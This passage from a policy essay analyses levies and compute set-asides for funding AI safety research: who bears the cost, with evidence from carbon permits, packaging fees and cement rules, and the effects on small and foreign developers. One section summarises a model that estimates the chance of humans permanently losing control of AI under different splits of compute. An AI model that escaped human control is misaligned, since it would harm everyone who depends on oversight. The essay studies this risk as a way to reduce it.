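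Stanciuc writes that the draft Anthropic circulated would pre-empt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. AB 1 deals with all three. If Congress passed something similar, California might keep a levy on developers but lose the evaluators who could check how developers used their compute. A levy would survive pre-emption better than a minimum share, because state tax officials could still collect it.

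Congress could also ban the levy itself. It banned state taxes on internet access temporarily in 1998 and permanently in 2016. No current proposal seems to ban state levies on AI.

None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the election could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so a federal research duty would probably need support from both parties. Until Congress acts, states can keep writing their own rules, and developers can keep challenging them in court.

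## Who bears the cost in the end

A government can make a developer pay a levy, but others may bear the cost. Customers bear it if the developer raises its prices, and investors bear it if they earn less. Staff and suppliers can also lose out, through lower pay or smaller orders.

### How much of a charge reaches customers

Pass-through is the fraction of a charge that the company paying it recovers through higher prices. In a competitive market, it depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to the price. Economists measure this reaction as an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small charge on each unit sold, and ignoring the minus sign on demand:

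*pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

Suppose a 1% higher price makes sellers offer 3% more and buyers buy 1% less. Pass-through is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, so a $1 charge raises the price by 75 cents and sellers pay the other 25. The side that responds more to price pays less of the charge. If sellers can make any amount at the same cost per unit, competition has already pushed the price down to that cost, so buyers pay the whole charge.

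A developer with no competitors may pass on only part of a charge to its customers. Suppose it spends $20 to serve each customer, would have 100 customers at a price of zero, and loses one for every dollar it adds to the price. Its best price is $60, which brings in 40 customers and a profit of $1,600. If the government charges it $10 per customer, its best price rises to $65. It passes on only half of the charge because a higher price would drive away too many customers. The fraction is always half when demand follows a straight line and the cost per unit is constant, but other demand curves give other fractions.

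A charge per token works like the $10, since it adds to the cost of every sale. But if the same developer must instead spend a fixed $500 on safety research, it keeps $1,100 at a price of $60 and only $1,075 at $65, so it has no reason to raise the price. In the short run, the money comes from investors or other projects. In the long run, an expensive research duty might drive some companies out of the market, and the rest could then charge more.

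A levy on revenue, probably the best base for a research fund, can fall mainly on developers or on their customers, depending on competition. Under a 1% levy, this monopoly would pay about 60 cents per customer but raise its price by only about 10 cents, so customers would bear about a sixth of the levy. Competitors whose prices barely cover their costs would have to pass on nearly all of it.

### Carbon permits in Spain

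Some of the best evidence on pass-through comes from electricity. In 2005 the EU began requiring power stations to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, used data from Spain's electricity auctions to compare prices with the emissions costs of the plants that set those prices. When those costs rose by €1, the price rose by more than 80 cents on average. Households and factories hardly cut their electricity use when the price goes up, and power companies had little reason to accept a smaller margin.

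The power companies had received most of their emissions permits for free. But a coal plant that used a permit could no longer sell it, so its owner counted the permit's market price as a cost and raised its bids to cover it. Customers therefore paid for permits that the companies had never bought. According to UC3M, a university in Madrid, the windfall was worth 80% of the emissions costs. A government that capped compute for capability research and gave developers free, tradable permits could cause the same problem.

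### The argument over grocery prices

Researchers disagree much more about extended producer responsibility (EPR) for packaging. Lakhan, a researcher at York University in Toronto, estimated in *Modeling direct and total economic impacts* (2025) that a proposed New York law would raise the price of packaged goods by 4.25–6.75%, or $38–61 a month for a family of four. Lakhan assumed that producers would pass 80% of the law's cost on to consumers, and did not measure this share.

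His own cost figures imply a much smaller increase. He puts the direct cost at $1.28 billion a year. If consumers paid 80% of that, New York's 7.7 million households would each pay about $11 a month. A family of four buys more than the average household, but is unlikely to buy three to five times as much. He also predicts that a gallon of milk in a 60-gram plastic jug would cost 16 cents more, although recycling 60 grams of packaging costs about 3 cents even at his highest average rate. Plastic costs more to recycle than most packaging, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

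*Impact of EPR for Packaging on Consumer Prices* (Dimino, 2022) compared actual prices. Researchers at the consultancy RRS shopped online for 17 products in three pairs of Canadian cities. In each pair, one city was in a province that had EPR for packaging and the other was in a province that didn't. Of 118 price comparisons, 90 showed no difference, 18 showed a higher price in the city without EPR, and 10 a higher price in the city with it. The EPR fees averaged less than 1% of the product's price.

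This study can't show that companies absorbed the fees. The many identical prices suggest that retailers often charge the same across several provinces. If so, shoppers in all of those provinces may have paid a little for EPR. The fees were also too small to stand out from other price differences, since the price of a whole basket differed by up to 4.6% between paired stores and by 7.3% between two Safeway shops in Oregon.

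*Economic impacts to consumers from extended producer responsibility (EPR) regulation* (Bose, 2022) took a third approach, using official data on how much packaging contributes to the price of food. Bose concluded that even a doubling of packaging costs would raise prices by less than 1%, though by more in poor areas with few shops. That estimate is plausible because packaging is a small part of the price. In support of it, Bose argues less convincingly that low profit margins on groceries are a sign of strong competition, which would make costs harder to pass on. Competition stops a company from passing on a cost that its rivals don't have, but nearly all the competitors pay EPR fees.

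These studies had different funding. Oregon's environment department commissioned the RRS study. Columbia University, where Bose teaches, received money for related research from the Recycling Partnership, an organisation that supports EPR, though Bose reports receiving none personally. Lakhan (2021) stated in *Modeling impact on consumer packaged goods pricing* that neither he nor York University had received any funding for an earlier version of his estimate. The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, hosts the 2025 version on its website.

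The UK government designed the packaging scheme and also produced the official estimate of its cost. *Introducing Extended Producer Responsibility for Packaging (pEPR)* (2024), from the environment department, Defra, puts the direct cost to business at about £1.35 billion a year. The Scottish Government's *Packaging* describes Defra's research on prices. Officials had too little data to calculate elasticities, so they assumed that businesses would pass on 50% of the cost to customers under a monopoly and 100% under perfect competition, with a central figure of 85% taken from an earlier review of the evidence. On that central figure, the average household pays £47.64 a year, or 91 pence a week.

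Neither the 85% nor Lakhan's 80% is a measurement of packaging fees. British companies received their first invoices only in October 2025, according to *Final EPR fees published* (2025), a notice from the grocery industry body IGD, which expected the fees to add to food inflation. Lakhan accepted in an earlier paper, *EPR Frequently Asked Questions White Paper* (2023), that the true effect on prices was unknown. The official estimate still seems the most reasonable, because its total is consistent with what companies have to pay. It also shows that customers can bear most of a charge without noticing it.

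### What this means for AI prices

Existing estimates suggest that AI customers would bear a good part of a charge on each sale. Gan, the economist who modelled compute for safety research, cites a 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues that found a short-run demand elasticity for tokens of just above 1. If the supply elasticity were 3, close to 75% of the charge would be passed on to customers through higher prices.

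But supply may be much less flexible than that. Anthropic has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments. If a 1% higher price raised supply by only 0.2%, developers would pass about 17% of the cost on to customers, because they would keep selling nearly everything they could produce. As new data centres opened, supply would become more flexible and customers would pay a larger share.

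Cheap open-weight models also limit what a developer can charge. If customers can easily switch to an untaxed model, the elasticity of demand for taxed models might be 9 instead of 1, and the share of the levy passed on to customers would fall from 75% to 25%. Taxing the companies that host open-weight models would reduce this effect. The effect would also be smaller for the most capable models, which have fewer substitutes.

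OpenAI's losses make it harder to predict how it would respond to a levy. A company that sells at a loss to win customers might absorb a small levy for the same reason, at its investors' expense. Investors won't accept losses forever, though, and a levy might bring forward a price rise the company was already planning. Customers with long fixed-price contracts would be protected until renewal, unless those contracts let the developer pass on new taxes. People who pay a flat monthly fee might get lower usage limits instead of a higher bill.

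Most customers would probably never see a price increase, because AI prices have been falling quickly. According to Stanford's AI Index, the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later. Even if prices only halved each year, a 1% levy that customers paid in full would mean they reached any given price about five days later.

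### Taking compute from customers or from research

Requiring developers to set aside a share of their compute for safety research can leave customers with less service even if prices don't change, because chips running safety experiments aren't available to handle customers' questions. In Gan's 2026 model, a regulator has to decide whether extra compute for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

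The model follows one developer for 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At first, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the model, this split leads to a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The regulator tries to reduce that chance without taking more than about two months' worth of service from customers or delaying any advance in capability by more than a year.

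Suppose the compute for extra safety research comes from customers. If the split stays the same throughout, safety research can rise to about 15% of compute while customers' share falls to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 58%. Doing most of the safety research early works better, because the knowledge helps for longer and each chip is less useful to customers while the models are weaker. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5% cuts the chance to 51%. When plans could also slow capability research, the best one Gan found lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

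Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays the day when the developer finishes and frees that compute. If customers could then use it, they lose a lot from the delay. In the baseline, it is better to take safety compute from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after that day. If they would receive less, some should also come from capability research.

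This result depends heavily on the starting split, which Gan assumed. If capability research begins with more than 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, no matter how much compute customers could later use. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute, so at least 73% went elsewhere. Gan therefore concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

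The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. Gan also assumed that half of safety learning continues without any dedicated compute, that quadrupling the compute doubles the other half, and that the danger ends when the developer reaches its goal. When Gan let the danger continue after that, a simple fixed split within the same limit on lost services left the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

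The model measures how much service customers would lose but doesn't include prices, so it can't show who would lose money. A developer with less compute to sell might raise its prices and recover much of the lost revenue. If it took the compute from capability research instead, customers would wait longer for better models and investors might wait longer for profits.

### When the polluter's customers pay

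Critics can object that AI companies defeat the polluter-pays principle when they pass the charge on to their customers. A legislature might promise to charge rich AI companies, but a small accountancy firm that uses a chatbot would end up paying. Lakhan makes the same objection to packaging fees, adding that they hurt poor households most because those households spend a larger share of their income on packaged goods.

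Under the polluter-pays principle, customers are supposed to pay. The OECD's 1972 text called for the price of goods to reflect the cost of controlling the pollution they cause. If bricks become more expensive because the kiln needs a filter, builders, rather than the family downwind, pay for clean air. In the same way, users of a risky AI model would pay to make it safer. Without the charge, more of the cost would fall on outsiders such as a hospital's patients.

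In Spain, customers paid for power companies' emissions, and the companies kept most of the money, so the polluters profited. A levy on AI developers that funds safety research avoids that outcome, even if their customers pay the whole levy.

The reply is also less convincing when a charge treats very different users alike. A school that uses AI to plan lessons would pay the same rate as a company that runs autonomous hacking tools. And if nearly everyone comes to use AI, its customers and the taxpayers will be mostly the same people. But customers would still pay in proportion to their use, which seems fairer than charging people who avoid AI. At a rate of 0.4%, a business that spends $1,000 a month on AI would pay at most about $4 more.

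Lakhan also argues that any fee large enough to make companies redesign their packaging will raise prices for consumers. But a company can gain from a better design even when customers pay the whole fee, because its lower fee lets it undercut competitors that still owe the higher rate. A research levy doesn't need to change anyone's behaviour to be useful, since it pays for research directly.

### Small companies and large ones

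According to *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising concerns about safety in September 2026, while critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation. One version of this argument is that new duties protect the companies already at the top.

The cement industry offers some evidence about who bears the cost of pollution rules. Stephen Ryan (2012) studied what happened to American cement makers after Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990. The changes made it much more expensive to open a plant, so fewer competitors entered the market and existing companies gained. Ryan estimated that the changes cost the cement market at least $810 million, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

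Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had a similar effect on companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring traffic. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained market share. These changes had mostly faded by the end of that year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

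Both laws imposed costs that don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A research duty that cost every developer $50 million would do the same, taking 10% of revenue from a developer that earned $500 million and 0.1% from one that earned $50 billion. A levy on revenue would take the same percentage from both. Faivre and Cen also point out that small firms can often comply with a tax without hiring new staff, because they already file tax returns.

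A legislature could reduce the burden further by charging only revenue above a threshold. If the levy were 0.4% of revenue above $500 million, a developer with $600 million in revenue would owe $400,000. The developer would also benefit from any published results, which might save a small company more than it paid in levy. The chips needed to train a frontier model are a far greater obstacle to new developers than a levy of this size.

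The larger danger for small companies comes from duties that require them to deal closely with a regulator. An established developer can afford lawyers and inspectors, and it may help define safety research to match work it already does. A start-up with a new approach would have to persuade officials that its work counted. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from research orders and minimum shares, even if they have to pay a levy later.

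### Developers abroad

Another worry is that companies in China or elsewhere will overtake developers that have to pay for safety. Environmental rules have sometimes made factories less productive. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) studied American plants between 1972 and 1993 and linked stricter air quality rules to a fall of about 2.6% in the productivity of polluting plants. The estimated fall was larger after some corrections.

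Europe's carbon market has a better record. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2023) compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and found that the market cut emissions by about 10%, with no significant loss of profits or jobs. Raphael Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that it increased regulated companies' patenting of low-carbon technology by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. Free permits presumably helped these companies stay competitive, and AI developers paying a levy would get no equivalent help.

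The effect on a developer depends heavily on the size of the charge. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, spends the same amount on compute, and quadruples its compute every year. A 0.4% levy would cost it $160 million. Even if all of that came out of its compute budget, the developer would make up the difference in about a day. If a law instead required it to move a quarter of its compute from other work to safety research, it would take about two and a half months to catch up.

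Whether a country can accept that depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project's example assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so losing two and a half months looks acceptable. If the lead is only a few months, the same duty could use up most of it. A levy on domestic sales would at least charge foreign developers the same rate in that market, although they would pay nothing on sales elsewhere.

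Developers can also lose time because they did too little safety research, as OpenAI did when it paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Research that prevented one such incident could save a developer more time than it would lose to a small levy. A 25% share of compute would be harder to justify on those grounds alone.
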